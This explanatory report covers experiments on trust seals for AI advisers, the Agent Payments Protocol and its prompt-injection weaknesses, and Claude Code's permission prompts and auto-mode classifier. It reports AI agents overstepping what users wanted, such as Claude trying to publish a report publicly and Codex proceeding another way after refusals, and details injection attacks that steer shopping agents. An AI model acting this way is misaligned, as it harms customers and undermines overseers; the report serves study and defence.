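Participants imagined that they had inherited €100,000 and were using an online bank, FinAid, to invest some of it. (The paper's abstract gives the sum as €10,000, which can't be right, because the median participant invested €60,000.) The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of four advisers.

| Adviser | Participants | What they read about it |
|---|---|---|
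| FinBot, no assurance | 129 | FinAid had used this AI since 2022 |
| FinBot, certified | 130 | TÜV, a German inspection body best known for checking cars, had confirmed that FinBot met standards and followed appropriate processes |
| FinBot, verified | 133 | A mathematical proof guaranteed that FinBot functioned correctly |
| Holger Müller, human | 128 | An outside body had audited his training and work processes |

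The descriptions also stated that TÜV's certificate did not ensure that FinBot worked correctly, and that the proof did not ensure that FinBot followed appropriate processes. TÜV has an AI laboratory but was not yet certifying AI systems. The researchers used its name because Germans know it.

After a mock consultation about their finances, all participants saw the same portfolio of government bonds, property funds, shares and cryptocurrencies. They could hand over any sum from nothing to €100,000, and the rest would go into an account that lost value to inflation and charges. They then rated how much they trusted the adviser, how much they mistrusted it, how dependable it was and how well they understood what it did.

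Finally, half of the participants read that the adviser had gained 10% a year over five years, which would have turned €60,000 into about €96,600. The other half read that it had lost 3% a year, which would have reduced the same investment to about €51,500. Participants then rated the adviser again.

### What a mathematical proof guarantees

A test checks a system on examples, while formal verification proves mathematically that the system has some property for every possible input. If a bank's questionnaire has ten questions with five possible answers each, there are about 9.8 million ways to fill it in. A test with 10,000 imaginary clients would cover about 0.1% of them, while a proof would cover them all.

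Tausch and colleagues give an example of a property that a bank might want to prove:

∀x: (RiskAverse(x) → LowRisk(f(x))) ∧ (RiskSeeking(x) → PossiblyHighRisk(f(x)))

In the formula, x stands for a client's answers and f(x) for the portfolio the system recommends. The formula requires a low-risk portfolio for every risk-averse client and allows a high-risk one for any client who seeks risk. A program called a solver searches for a client whose portfolio breaks this rule. The developers have an error to fix if it finds one, and the rule holds for everyone if it proves that no such client exists.

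A proof that the system satisfies the formula is a stronger guarantee than a certificate, but it covers only what the formula specifies. The system could satisfy the formula and still lose money every year, and the bank's definition of "low-risk" could be a poor one. Customers would have to read the formula to find this out. Most can only read the bank's statement that a proof exists, and that statement is much easier to fake than a proof. A TÜV certificate at least carries a name that people know from car inspections.

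The experiment's wording may have added to the difficulty. Participants read that there was a proof of FinBot's "correct functioning", which sounds broader than a rule about risk preferences. The researchers acknowledge that they did not explain verification at length.

### What participants did with the money

Tausch and colleagues expected trust and investment to be lowest for the FinBot without assurance, higher for the certified one and highest for the verified one.

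| | No assurance | Certified | Verified | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.04 | 3.27 |
| Dependability (1 to 7) | 4.43 | 4.45 | 4.41 | 4.72 |
| Own understanding of the adviser (1 to 5) | 2.95 | 3.16 | 3.30 | 3.25 |
| Mean sum invested | €51,673 | €54,454 | €56,020 | €59,696 |
| Median sum invested | €50,000 | €50,000 | €65,000 | €62,500 |

Trust, mistrust and dependability hardly differed between the three versions of FinBot. Participants said they understood the verified FinBot better than the one without assurance, but feeling better informed did not make them more trusting.

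The median investment was €15,000 higher for the verified FinBot than for the one without assurance, but the means differed by only about €4,300. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups in either of their statistical tests. Participants tended to choose round sums such as €50,000 or €80,000, so a few people choosing differently could shift the median by thousands of euros.

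Individual investments varied widely, with a standard deviation of about €31,000. With about 130 people per group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in means runs from roughly −€3,300 to +€11,900. The experiment doesn't show that verification raises investment, but it doesn't rule out an increase that a bank would care about.

Differences in trust accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the sums invested. A seal that raised trust might therefore have raised investment too, but these seals did not raise trust.

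### One result against a proof

News of a gain or loss on the investment affected trust much more than the type of assurance did. Participants who read about a gain rated the adviser's dependability at 4.91 out of 7, compared with 3.42 for those who read about a loss. Trust differed by 1.25 standard deviations, so the average participant who read about a gain trusted the adviser more than about 89% of those who read about a loss did. Gain or loss explained roughly 28% of the variation in trust after the news, while the type of assurance had explained 0.3% of the variation before it.

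Tausch and colleagues consider this a problem, because investment results depend on much besides the adviser's quality. However, the news attributed the result to both the market and the adviser's strategy, so participants had some reason to change their minds. It is harder to justify how much more a single result influenced them than a proof did. An adviser can respect a client's wishes and still lose money in a falling market, so a loss doesn't contradict the proof.

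The researchers also expected a loss to reduce trust more for an adviser with an assurance seal, because the seal would have raised expectations. The data don't clearly support this. Trust fell after a loss for all four advisers, and the size of the drop didn't differ reliably between any two of them.

The weight participants gave to results fits what people say in interviews. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), an interview study of AI labels, found that the two biggest sources of trust were a responsible authority and personal experience. A family's first booking may therefore affect its trust in a travel agent more than a badge does.

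### How much the experiment can show

Participants could not gain or lose money, so they had little reason to study the assurance. Tausch and colleagues plan a follow-up with real incentives and a longer explanation of verification. The experiment also tested only one version of each seal. Perhaps most importantly, each participant saw only one adviser. A customer who compares a certified adviser with an uncertified one may notice the certificate more than someone who sees only one.

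Earlier research on seals also gave mixed results. Tausch and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Houston and Taylor of WebTrust, a seal for online shops. The seal covered business and security practices, but consumers took it as a sign of good products. A 2008 study by Kim and colleagues found that seals had no effect on trust, while other research from 2016 found that they increased trust in online shops. Adam and colleagues suggested in 2020 that a seal helps only up to a certain level of trustworthiness. That explanation doesn't fit the robo-advisor experiment especially well, because trust in the FinBot without assurance was near the middle of the scale and had room to rise.

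*Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski and colleagues, 2023) found that labels had a stronger effect on trust and willingness to use an AI system when the stakes were high. Labels could ease worries about privacy, but worries about performance were harder to address. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally had no effect, except among people who trusted the institution behind them. Participants most wanted seals for mathematical verification, which were also the seals they understood least. Wischnewski worked on both this study and the robo-adviser experiment, so those two studies' results are not entirely independent.

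The most favourable recent evidence comes from *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026). In three experiments, a certification label increased trust in an AI system and the intention to use it, and a label that listed the principles behind it worked better than a plain one. The first experiment had 128 unpaid volunteers, recruited through social media and direct messages. It measured what people said they would do, and assurance did not change answers of that kind in the robo-adviser experiment.

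De Almeida and colleagues also found that people who had seen a labelled system trusted an unlabelled one less. Few agents have a label yet, so this reaction could reduce trust in many sound agents, especially those from small developers that can't afford an audit.

A label can also make people less careful. OwnYourAI, an AI vendor, summarises an experiment in which people trusted certified AI systems about 11% more than uncertified ones before using them, and were about 5% less vigilant. This account is second-hand, but the combination would be worrying if the certified system were bad.

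### Choosing between good and bad systems

Higher trust is useful only if it goes to the systems that deserve it. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, tested this with 330 people, who each made 30 decisions and earned a £0.10 bonus for every correct answer. Participants judged whether skin marks were cancerous, whether to approve loans and whether hotel reviews were genuine. For each decision, they could answer themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems.

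Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw each system's accuracy score, but a third of the bad systems scored high, just as a product can do well on a benchmark and badly in use. A final group of 30 also saw a rating of each system's data quality, which identified every bad system.

The following table shows how often a participant who delegates should get the right answer, based on these figures. The researchers assumed that people working alone would be right about 55% of the time.

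| Bad systems out of ten | Picking at random | Picking a system with a high score | Chance that a high-scoring system is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 88% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 67% |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 25% |

When six systems are bad, the market is worth using only with the score. When nine are bad, delegating is a mistake even for someone who always follows the score, because most high-scoring systems are bad.

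Participants who saw no scores delegated too little when most systems were good and too much when most were bad, and they learned little over the 30 rounds. Those who saw the accuracy score avoided bad systems much of the time and earned clearly more when three or six of the ten were bad. The score did not change how often they delegated.

Participants who could identify every bad system still gave only about 58% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and so earned around a fifth less than they could have. Erlei and colleagues suggest that some people may dislike the risk. Better information therefore doesn't guarantee more adoption, which counts against the claim that people are only waiting for trust signals.

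The results of this experiment and the one with FinBot are compatible, because an assurance may do little for someone judging a single adviser and still help someone choosing among ten. Erlei and colleagues also gave their participants advantages that a family lacks. The participants knew how often bad systems had a high score, nobody could forge a score, and they learned after each decision whether it was correct.

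People do worse when they have to judge whether the signal itself is genuine. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed AI-written search answers to a representative sample of US adults, as part of an experiment with 4,927 people. Reference links increased trust in the answers equally whether the links were valid, broken or made up. Trust also rose when a made-up figure showed that many users had found an answer helpful, and fell when the figure was low.

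Seals may have the same weakness. Amtivo's survey *Britain's trust problem* asked people in the UK about real and invented trust marks, and some claimed to know the invented ones. About 65% had never seen TrustMark, which is real, and 34% had seen the CE or UKCA mark without knowing what it meant. Amtivo sells certification and benefits from such concerns, but the results suggest that a fraudster could invent a seal instead of copying a real one.

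### Opinions and actions

Labels can also change what people say about a system without changing its influence on them. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people talk to a chatbot about a real personal conflict. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, an older AI model, and the researchers had instructed it to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable. A banner above the chat gave no warning, stated that the chatbot was AI, warned that it might agree with users who were wrong, or gave that warning and added that such agreement can harm relationships and well-being.

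Stating that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. The two stronger warnings reduced trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, and people were less likely to say they would use it again. But participants remained about as sure that they had been in the right, and were no more willing to apologise or make amends. Small effects are still possible, because the confidence intervals for participants' belief that they were right extend to reductions of 0.19 and 0.20 standard deviations. The researchers had set 0.15 as the smallest effect worth detecting. These outcomes were survey answers, not observed behaviour.

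Showing more of what an AI can do had little effect on trust either. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, September 2026) reports an experiment with 270 US Reddit users. An assistant beside a Reddit post only summarised the post or also tagged its topics and checked its facts. Some participants also saw a short explanation of the assistant's output. Participants who saw all three functions noticed that the assistant could do more, but they did not reliably rate it as more intelligent, able, honest or caring. The explanation made no reliable difference.

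Asisof, Sou and Nißen (2026), in *Keeping Agents Honest*, studied cues that encourage people to check an answer, such as "I'm not sure". In their studies, people who checked an agent's answer through its own explanations reported less trust and reliance than those who looked at its sources. A source helps users check an answer only if they open it, since Li and Aral's invented links raised trust as much as the real ones.

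### A mark for loyal agents

Participants in Mao and colleagues' experiment rated the assistant's ability at 5.40 out of 7 on average, but its concern for their interests at only 4.14. They could learn little about that concern from any of the seals described so far. A travel agent could pass every security test and still steer the family towards hotels that pay its developer a commission.

Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, and the GliaNet Alliance, which promotes a pledge for companies to act as fiduciaries, want a "Loyal Agent" mark for AI agents. A fiduciary has a duty to put a client's interests first, as a trustee does. The two organisations discussed the mark with a small group of technologists, advocates and non-profit leaders at a workshop in New York. Consumer Reports' *A Trust Governance Layer for AI Agents* describes the discussion.

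Participants disagreed about what loyalty should require. One option was a duty to do no harm, which resembles a duty of care. The family's agent would satisfy it by protecting their passport details and avoiding fake hotels. The stricter option was a duty to actively advance the customer's interests, which an agent would fail if it ranked a commission-paying hotel above an equally good but cheaper one. Some participants wanted three levels of loyalty, and others wanted a simple yes or no. A single standard would be easier to read, but setting one would require agreement on how much loyalty is enough.

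Loyalty in the stricter sense is partly testable. An auditor could offer the agent pairs of hotels that differed only in whether they paid commission, and swap which of the two paid. An agent that ignored commission would choose the paying hotel about half the time. In 100 independent trials, it would choose the paying one more than 60 times only about 2% of the time, so a count above 60 would be grounds for suspicion. Formal verification could in principle prove that changing the commission never changes the recommendation, but such proofs are difficult and take a lot of computing. This one would also miss a developer who favoured its partners in another way, such as by leaving their rivals out of the search results.

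Workshop participants did not settle who would issue the mark. The issuer could be Consumer Reports, a new professional association, or a movement like B Corp, which certifies companies for their social and environmental conduct. The evidence on seals suggests the choice matters a great deal, because people respond to issuers they already trust. Participants also thought it practical to build on existing technical standards instead of inventing new ones.

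The workshop ended with plans to match existing technical standards to definitions of loyalty, write a handbook that applies the duties of care and loyalty to business practice, study which marks work for consumers, continue the discussion and hold a larger meeting. The organisers also asked whether consumers and businesses would value such a mark.

A study modeled on the experiment by Erlei and colleagues would answer that question better than a survey asking whether people trust the mark. Participants would choose among agents, and their bonuses would depend on the choice. Some agents would be disloyal, and a few of these would have the mark anyway. The researchers would count how often participants picked an agent that worked against them.

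## Signed permission to pay: the Agent Payments Protocol

A seal describes an agent in general, but when an agent spends money, the shop and the bank need to know whether the customer allowed this particular purchase. Online payments are normally designed for a person who clicks "buy" on a website or app she trusts. If the family's household agent clicks instead, the shop can't tell whether the family wanted the item, and the bank can't easily tell the payment from fraud. If the agent buys the wrong thing, the family needs to be able to show what they had allowed.

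The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a set of rules for recording permission to pay in signed files. Google announced it in September 2025 and is working on it with more than 60 companies, including American Express and PayPal, according to IBM's *AI gets a wallet*. Version 0.2, from April 2026, added support for purchases that an agent completes while the user is away. Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* gives the example of an agent buying limited tickets the moment they go on sale.

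AP2 has two kinds of mandate. The checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the shop. The payment mandate covers the money and goes to the companies that handle the payment. Each can be open or closed. An open mandate contains conditions, such as a maximum price, while a closed mandate covers one specific purchase. (Version 0.1 had an intent mandate, a cart mandate and a payment mandate instead, and some researchers still use those names.)

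### Two concert tickets for at most $1,000

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes a customer who wants two concert tickets as soon as they become available, close to the main stage and for no more than $1,000. If the family asked its household agent to buy these tickets, the purchase would go as follows.

1. The agent drafts two open mandates. The checkout mandate lists the acceptable sellers and tickets and the quantity, two. The payment mandate sets the $1,000 cap and can also limit which card the agent uses, whom it pays and when. Both include the agent's public key, so that another program can't use them, and should include an early expiry time.
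2. A screen that involves no AI model, which AP2 calls a trusted surface, shows these conditions to a parent. It could belong to a digital wallet, a browser or a separate part of the agent's own app. The parent approves, for example with a fingerprint, and the software behind the screen signs both mandates. The parent can now leave.
3. When the tickets go on sale, the agent chooses a pair and fills a cart. The seller sends back a signed checkout, a file with the details of the order.
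4. The agent writes a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate for this cart and signs them with its own key. Both contain the same hash, a short code computed from the seller's checkout, so nobody can reuse them for a different cart.
5. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider, the company that supplies the family's card details, such as a digital wallet. The provider checks the signatures, compares the price with the cap and returns a payment token for this purchase.
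6. The agent sends the token and the two checkout mandates to the seller. The seller checks the signatures, that the cart is still the one it signed and that the tickets meet the conditions. It then passes the token to its payment processor.
7. The processor checks that the token and the payment mandates belong to this checkout, and takes the payment.
8. The seller signs a receipt for the checkout, and the processor signs one for the payment. Each receipt records whether the step succeeded and contains a hash of the closed mandate.

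Ordinary code has to do all this checking, even if a seller or wallet uses an AI model for other work. If the agent misread the request and put three tickets in the cart, the seller's software should refuse the order.

A parent who is present when the tickets go on sale doesn't need the open mandates. She sees the finished cart on the trusted surface and signs the closed mandates directly. The AP2 specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, notes that an ordinary online checkout could often do the same job. The open mandate is the more important addition because an ordinary checkout doesn't let a shop verify conditions that a customer set hours earlier.

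### Turning a wish into conditions

Version 0.2 defines only two conditions on the goods, a list of allowed sellers and a list of acceptable items with quantities. The agent therefore has to translate "close to the main stage" into a list of codes for particular tickets, which it can't do if the seller hasn't published those codes before the sale. A seller that can't confirm a condition can ask the parent to come back and approve the final cart, but by then the good seats may be gone. Developers can define new conditions, but a seller's software must reject any it doesn't recognise, so a new condition is useful only after sellers adopt it.

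The cap limits how much a mistake can cost. Suppose two pairs of acceptable tickets are on sale, one for $620 and one for $960. Both are under the $1,000 cap, so an agent that picks the more expensive pair for a bad reason costs the family $340, and no choice from the list could waste more than $380. A $700 cap would reduce that maximum to $80, but the family would get no tickets if the cheaper pair went up to $720.

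Caps on repeated purchases require a running total. If the family gives the agent $1,000 for a season of concerts, the price of each new purchase plus the amount already spent must not exceed $1,000. After purchases of $420 and $390, a $200 ticket would bring the total to $1,010, so the wallet should refuse it.

Limiting an agent to one purchase also requires a record of its earlier attempts. Without one, an agent could use the same open mandates with two sellers and buy both $960 pairs, for $1,920. AP2 forbids the agent to reuse an open mandate until it has a signed rejection of the last attempt, and the agent's developer must keep the AI model from tampering with those rejections. Wallets, card networks and processors may refuse a second purchase, but AP2 doesn't require them to. This is a weak point because AP2's designers treat every agent as a potential attacker, yet here they rely mainly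 on software that the agent's own developer writes.

The specification is still unclear about units. It gives a purchase cap in cents, but one example appears to use dollars (100.50), and it doesn't give a unit for the running total. A wallet that read 100,000 cents as dollars would raise the family's limit a hundredfold.

The agent also writes the conditions that the parent approves. An agent under someone else's influence could draft a cap of $10,000 or add an unfamiliar seller to the list, and only a parent who reads the screen would notice. People who approve many such screens tend to read them less carefully.

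### Whose signature it is

AP2 allows two ways of signing for the user. In one, the parent holds a digital credential from an outside issuer, such as a bank, and the wallet uses it to sign the mandates. One credential can authorise many agents. In the other, the company behind the agent shows the conditions in its own app and signs with its own key. This is simpler to set up, but the signature means only that the company vouches for the parent's consent. Every shop has to decide which companies to trust, because a dishonest one could sign mandates that no customer ever saw.

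AP2 leaves verifying an agent's identity to other protocols. Its designers argue that an agent doesn't need to be trustworthy if its mandates confine it tightly enough.

The split between the two mandates also protects the family's privacy. The seller receives the conditions on the goods, while the cap goes to the companies that handle the money. A seller who knew that the family would pay up to $1,000 would have a reason to charge close to that. But AP2 lets a seller act as its own payment processor, and such a seller might see the cap.

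### Verifiable Intent and the FIDO Alliance

In March 2026, Mastercard introduced Verifiable Intent, a format it developed with Google for proving what a user authorised. The format works with AP2 but doesn't depend on it. According to FIDO's chief technology officer, Nishant Kaushik, AP2 standardises how a user gives permission and how the parties pass it on, while Verifiable Intent standardises the evidence that a bank, card network or shop can check later. Verifiable Intent links the user to a key, usually through the user's device, and records the limits of the permission. Each party sees only the part of the record it needs, and none sees all of it, according to Mobile ID World's *Mastercard and Google Put Passkeys at the Heart of AI Payments*.

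Google and Mastercard gave both projects to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, on 28 April 2026. Two of its working groups are developing standards for agents (FIDO Alliance, 2026). The Payments Technical Working Group, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, is turning the two contributions into specifications for purchases by agents. The new Agentic Authentication Technical Working Group, chaired by members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, works on how people delegate tasks to agents and how services recognise an agent that acts for a verified user. Companies that sell agents and process payments lead the groups that will decide what counts as proof when a customer disputes a payment. No consumer organisation appears among the chairs or in the alliance's list of supporting statements.

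Both projects are at an early stage. AP2 is at version 0.2, and Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* specification is a draft, version 0.1. Researchers who wanted to test AP2 in mid-2026 found no complete public deployment. In August, Tom Loosemore, a founding partner of the consultancy Public Digital, wrote that agents were beginning to pay on their own only "at the margins". His briefing, *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), is for leaders of public services and established businesses.

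AP2 also has rivals, so a family's agent might be able to prove its permission at one ticket site but not at another. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single protocol will win and that shops will have to support several. McConvey's *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (2026) reports that the three companies are trying to make their protocols work together.

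### A valid signature on the wrong choice

A signature shows that the agent's purchase met the conditions and that nobody changed the order afterwards, but not why the agent chose those seats. Much of what the agent reads before it signs comes from sellers. AP2's designers consider preventing prompt injection infeasible, so they try to limit the damage through the conditions in the mandates.

Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, looked for weaknesses in version 0.2 as a whole. They divided a purchase into five phases, from setting up keys to keeping records, and considered five ways to arrange the agents involved. Even assuming that the cryptography works and that nobody can forge a signature, they found 48 threats, eight of which scored as high risk in at least one arrangement. They then built a test system and carried out attacks covering all eight. This shows that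 the attacks are possible, but not how often they would succeed against a real wallet or card network with its own fraud checks.

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, measured how often such attacks succeed. They ran Google's reference software for AP2 unchanged, with 51 fictional customers, and placed misleading text in product listings. The text could affect whose payment methods the agent looked up, what went into the signed cart, and which of the displayed products the agent preferred.

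| What the seller's text affected | Model | Trials | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose payment methods the agent looked up | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 90% |
| The contents of the signed cart | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 56% |
| The choice between displayed products | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 90 | 73% |

The first two kinds of text contain instructions to the agent, which a developer can train a model to distrust. The third kind contains only a false claim about the products, which leads the agent to choose the more expensive one. The cart then contains a real product at its displayed price, so every signature is valid and every check passes.

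These rates are for a persistent attacker. The researchers reworded the text over three rounds, and success rose from 32% to 90% for the payment lookup and from 14% to 56% for the cart. The third attack succeeded only 23% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the older of the two models. The researchers used the sample agent for customers who are present, but no real people took part. Some customers might have noticed the wrong product or price before approving the cart. They would have been less likely to notice a false claim about a product, and could not have stopped the payment lookup, which happens before there is a cart to approve.

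The weakness isn't specific to AP2 either. The false statement worked in 30 of 30 trials on one unrelated agent system and 29 of 30 on another, while neither system made the wrong choice in 30 trials without it. It also worked on all 17 Google models tested, at rates from 23% to 73%. It worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 41% of trials and on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 1.2%, often because Claude checked the claim with the seller or declined to recommend the unfamiliar product. It therefore seems possible to train models to resist the statement. But resistance didn't follow price or general ability, so a family can't infer it from a model's reputation. Newer models have been released since, and their rates may differ.

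The filter in Google's consumer assistant rejected the false statement in all eight trials when the researchers pasted it into the chat. When the assistant found a statement of this kind on a web page, it followed the statement in 7 to 12 of 12 trials, depending on the wording. It never recommended the more expensive product from a page without such a statement. An agent shopping for a family reads web pages, so the web page result is the relevant one. The samples are small, but the difference between the two settings is very large.

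An attacker can't forge a mandate without stealing a key or corrupting a company that holds one, but a seller may need only one sentence in a product listing to influence what an honest agent signs.

Google accepted the report about payment lookups as a bug of moderate severity and assigned an engineer to it. The behaviour still occurred in the reference software when Louck and colleagues wrote their paper.

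### How much the conditions catch

The agent that Louck and colleagues tested left the conditions in its mandates empty. AP2's other sample agent, for customers who are away, fills in a list of allowed payees and an amount limit. The researchers checked whether these two conditions would have stopped manipulated purchases from 27 models, but they did not run the attacks on that second agent.

| Manipulated purchase | Cases | Result of the check |
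|---|---|---|
| Payment redirected to another company | 634 | The payee list stops all of them |
| Price raised above the displayed one | 534 | A limit at the displayed price stops all of them |
| Extra item added, total unchanged | 597 | The amount limit stops none of them |
| More expensive product chosen | 567 | A tight limit stops all of them, a generous one doesn't |

The third row probably makes AP2 look weaker than it is, because the check left out AP2's condition on items, which requires the quantities in the cart to match the mandate exactly. A seller applying that condition should reject an extra item.

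The last row matches the concert example. Payee and item lists don't stop a seller from talking the agent into the $960 pair, because the family put both the seller and the tickets on them. Only a tight cap helps, and a family that doesn't know what good seats cost will tend to set a loose one.

### Tying the purchase to the listing

Louck and colleagues propose extra checks, which they call A-VIP. The main ones are simple comparisons that need no AI model.

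To protect payment details, the agent can no longer name the customer whose cards it wants to look up. Instead, it gets a single-use token that the wallet ties to the logged-in customer. To protect the cart, software saves a copy of the listing when the agent displays the products. Each item in the cart must appear in that copy at the same price, the total must equal the sum of the items, and the payment must go to the seller that displayed them.

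These checks can't detect a manipulated choice, because the cart matches the listing. Under A-VIP, the software therefore asks the customer to confirm if they gave no budget and the agent picks a product that costs more than the cheapest one meeting the request.

In the tests, the comparisons caught all seven kinds of altered cart and rejected no legitimate ones. As the researchers expected, they accepted all 68 carts that came from a manipulated choice, but the spending rule flagged all 68 for confirmation. The rule also asked for confirmation in 16 of 24 requests where the customer really did want the more expensive product. Those 16 requests gave no budget, while the other eight did. The same team designed the attacks and the defence, so an outside test with new attacks would be more convincing.

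Louck and colleagues acknowledge several limits of A-VIP. It can't tell whether a displayed price was fair. The spending rule doesn't react if the promoted product is also the cheapest, or if the seller bundles an unwanted accessory into a single listing. Confirmation protects only customers who read what they confirm.

Under the rule the researchers describe, a stated budget switches the question off, so the family with a $1,000 cap would not be asked when its agent was talked into the $960 pair. That is hard to reconcile with their claim that a budget removes the unnecessary questions without reducing protection. A stricter rule could ask whenever the price exceeded the cheapest suitable option by, say, 20%, whatever the budget. It would interrupt people more often, and a parent who had put the phone away might lose the tickets.

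### What a receipt settles in a dispute

After the purchase, the family's agent should hold the open and closed mandates and both receipts. The seller can keep copies of the checkout records, and the wallet, card network and processor can keep copies of the payment records. In a dispute, an investigator rechecks the signatures and conditions, recomputes the hash of the seller's checkout and confirms that each receipt refers to the right mandate. Whether these checks help the family depends on the complaint.

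| The family's complaint | What the records can show |
|---|---|
| The agent paid $1,200 | The payment broke the cap, and the wallet should have refused it |
| The seats differ from the order | The seller's signed checkout lists what it promised |
| Nobody here approved this | A signature from the parent's own credential is strong evidence against the family, and one from the agent's company is weaker |
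| There were cheaper seats just as good | The purchase met the family's conditions, so the records support the seller |

A saved copy of the listing, as in A-VIP, would help with the last complaint because it would at least show which cheaper seats the agent passed over.

AP2's records provide evidence, but the protocol doesn't specify who bears the loss, how long each party must keep its files or how the family can get a copy from the seller. Card networks and courts would settle liability under their own rules.

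Loosemore's briefing gives a simple version of the same process from the shop's side. Before an agent does anything important, the service makes three checks:

- **Who sent this?** The service verifies the signature of the company that runs the agent.
- **What did the person allow?** The permission must cover this exact action, and it must not have expired or been cancelled.
- **What are the service's own limits?** These include spending caps and a fresh "are you sure?" before anything unusual or irreversible.

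If all three checks succeed, the service acts and issues a receipt to the person, who can then see, stop and challenge what the agent did. If any fails, the service refuses and gives a reason. Because the service makes the checks, a hijacked agent can't skip them, even if it ignores its instructions.

AP2 covers the second check in detail but leaves the first mostly to other protocols. For the third, a bank or seller can still demand extra confirmation, much as banks do now for card payments. The main difference is the receipts. In AP2, the seller sends its receipt to the agent, which may be the program that made the mistake. AP2 recommends notifying the user about purchases, but the agent's developer decides how. Loosemore also wants customers to be able to undo the action, as did many people in SEON's survey, but AP2's receipts only prove that it happened.

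Many agents, such as those that work through the customer's own browser and login, may carry no permission that a shop can check. Loosemore advises services to treat a valid login as evidence that someone controls the account, not as proof that a person made the request. If the family's agent bought the tickets this way, the family would have no mandate to produce in a dispute, only an order confirmation and whatever record the agent kept.

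## Permission prompts and automatic checks in Claude Code

A family can write down in advance which tickets an agent may buy and for how much, but nobody can list all of the hundreds of actions an agent will choose while writing software. The usual safeguard for these actions is the permission prompt. Anthropic has published detailed figures on how people answer these prompts in its coding agent, Claude Code, and in August 2026 it began to replace them with an automatic check.

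Suppose a developer at Kestrel Bags asks Claude Code to fix a bug that rounds refunds down. The agent reads some files, edits one, runs the shop's tests, installs a missing package and uploads the change to the company's shared code. Any of these steps could go wrong. For example, a command could delete customer records. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that the effects of such actions may never appear in the finished code, so reading it afterwards might not reveal them.

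### What the developer sees

Claude Code has several permission modes, and a status bar shows which one is on. The table is based on Anthropic's *Permission modes*.

| Mode | What the developer sees |
|---|---|
| Manual | A prompt before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network |
| Accept edits | No prompts for edits inside the project, but prompts for most other actions |
| Plan | A written plan to approve before Claude edits anything |
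| Auto | No routine prompts, and a notification when the automatic check blocks an action |
| Bypass permissions | Almost no prompts, and no automatic check |

Claude Code originally asked permission for every file edit and command by default, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the starting mode for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, as Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) had announced a week earlier. By 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). In October, Anthropic announced auto mode as the default in most of its other Claude apps, so the change also affects people who never write code.

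### How the automatic check works

In auto mode, each action goes through a fixed order of decisions.

1. Claude Code applies any rules the developer has written, such as "always allow the test command" or "never upload". It sets aside rules so broad that they would let almost any command skip the check.
2. It lets Claude read files and edit most files inside the project without review.
3. It sends nearly everything else to a classifier, a second AI model that judges whether an action is destructive, sends data to strangers or goes beyond the request.

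Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier as having two stages. A quick yes-or-no filter errs on the side of blocking, and a slower review re-examines whatever the filter blocks. The classifier receives the developer's messages and Claude's commands, but not Claude's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages it has read. Claude's explanations therefore can't influence the decision, and instructions hidden in a web page don't reach the classifier directly. But the classifier also can't distinguish details Claude looked up, such as which job to cancel, from details it made up.

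Anthropic tested an early version of the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. The company also collected 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, and the classifier missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a developer who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the team's shared history.

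### After a block

When the classifier blocks an action, the developer gets a notification and can approve a retry from the "Recently blocked" tab. Claude receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach without trying to bypass the block. In one case at Anthropic, a report failed to upload to an internal drive and Claude tried to publish it on a public website. Auto mode stopped it and asked the user how to proceed.

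After auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the developer for permission. If the developer approves the action, auto mode resumes. The final check is therefore the same kind of prompt that auto mode replaced. Developers may read these prompts more carefully because they are rare, but Anthropic doesn't report how developers answer them.

It can also be unclear how much a refusal covers. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed a developer who had refused several requests from OpenAI's Codex. Codex eventually stopped prompting him and continued another way, and he couldn't tell whether it was still respecting his refusals. The researchers want tools to distinguish "don't read my password file" from "don't do anything that needs my password".

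If a developer tells Claude Code "don't push" (meaning don't upload), its classifier blocks matching actions until she lifts the ban. Unlike a written rule, the ban exists only in the conversation, and Anthropic warns that it can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space.

### The planted command

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it gave when it first described auto mode. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

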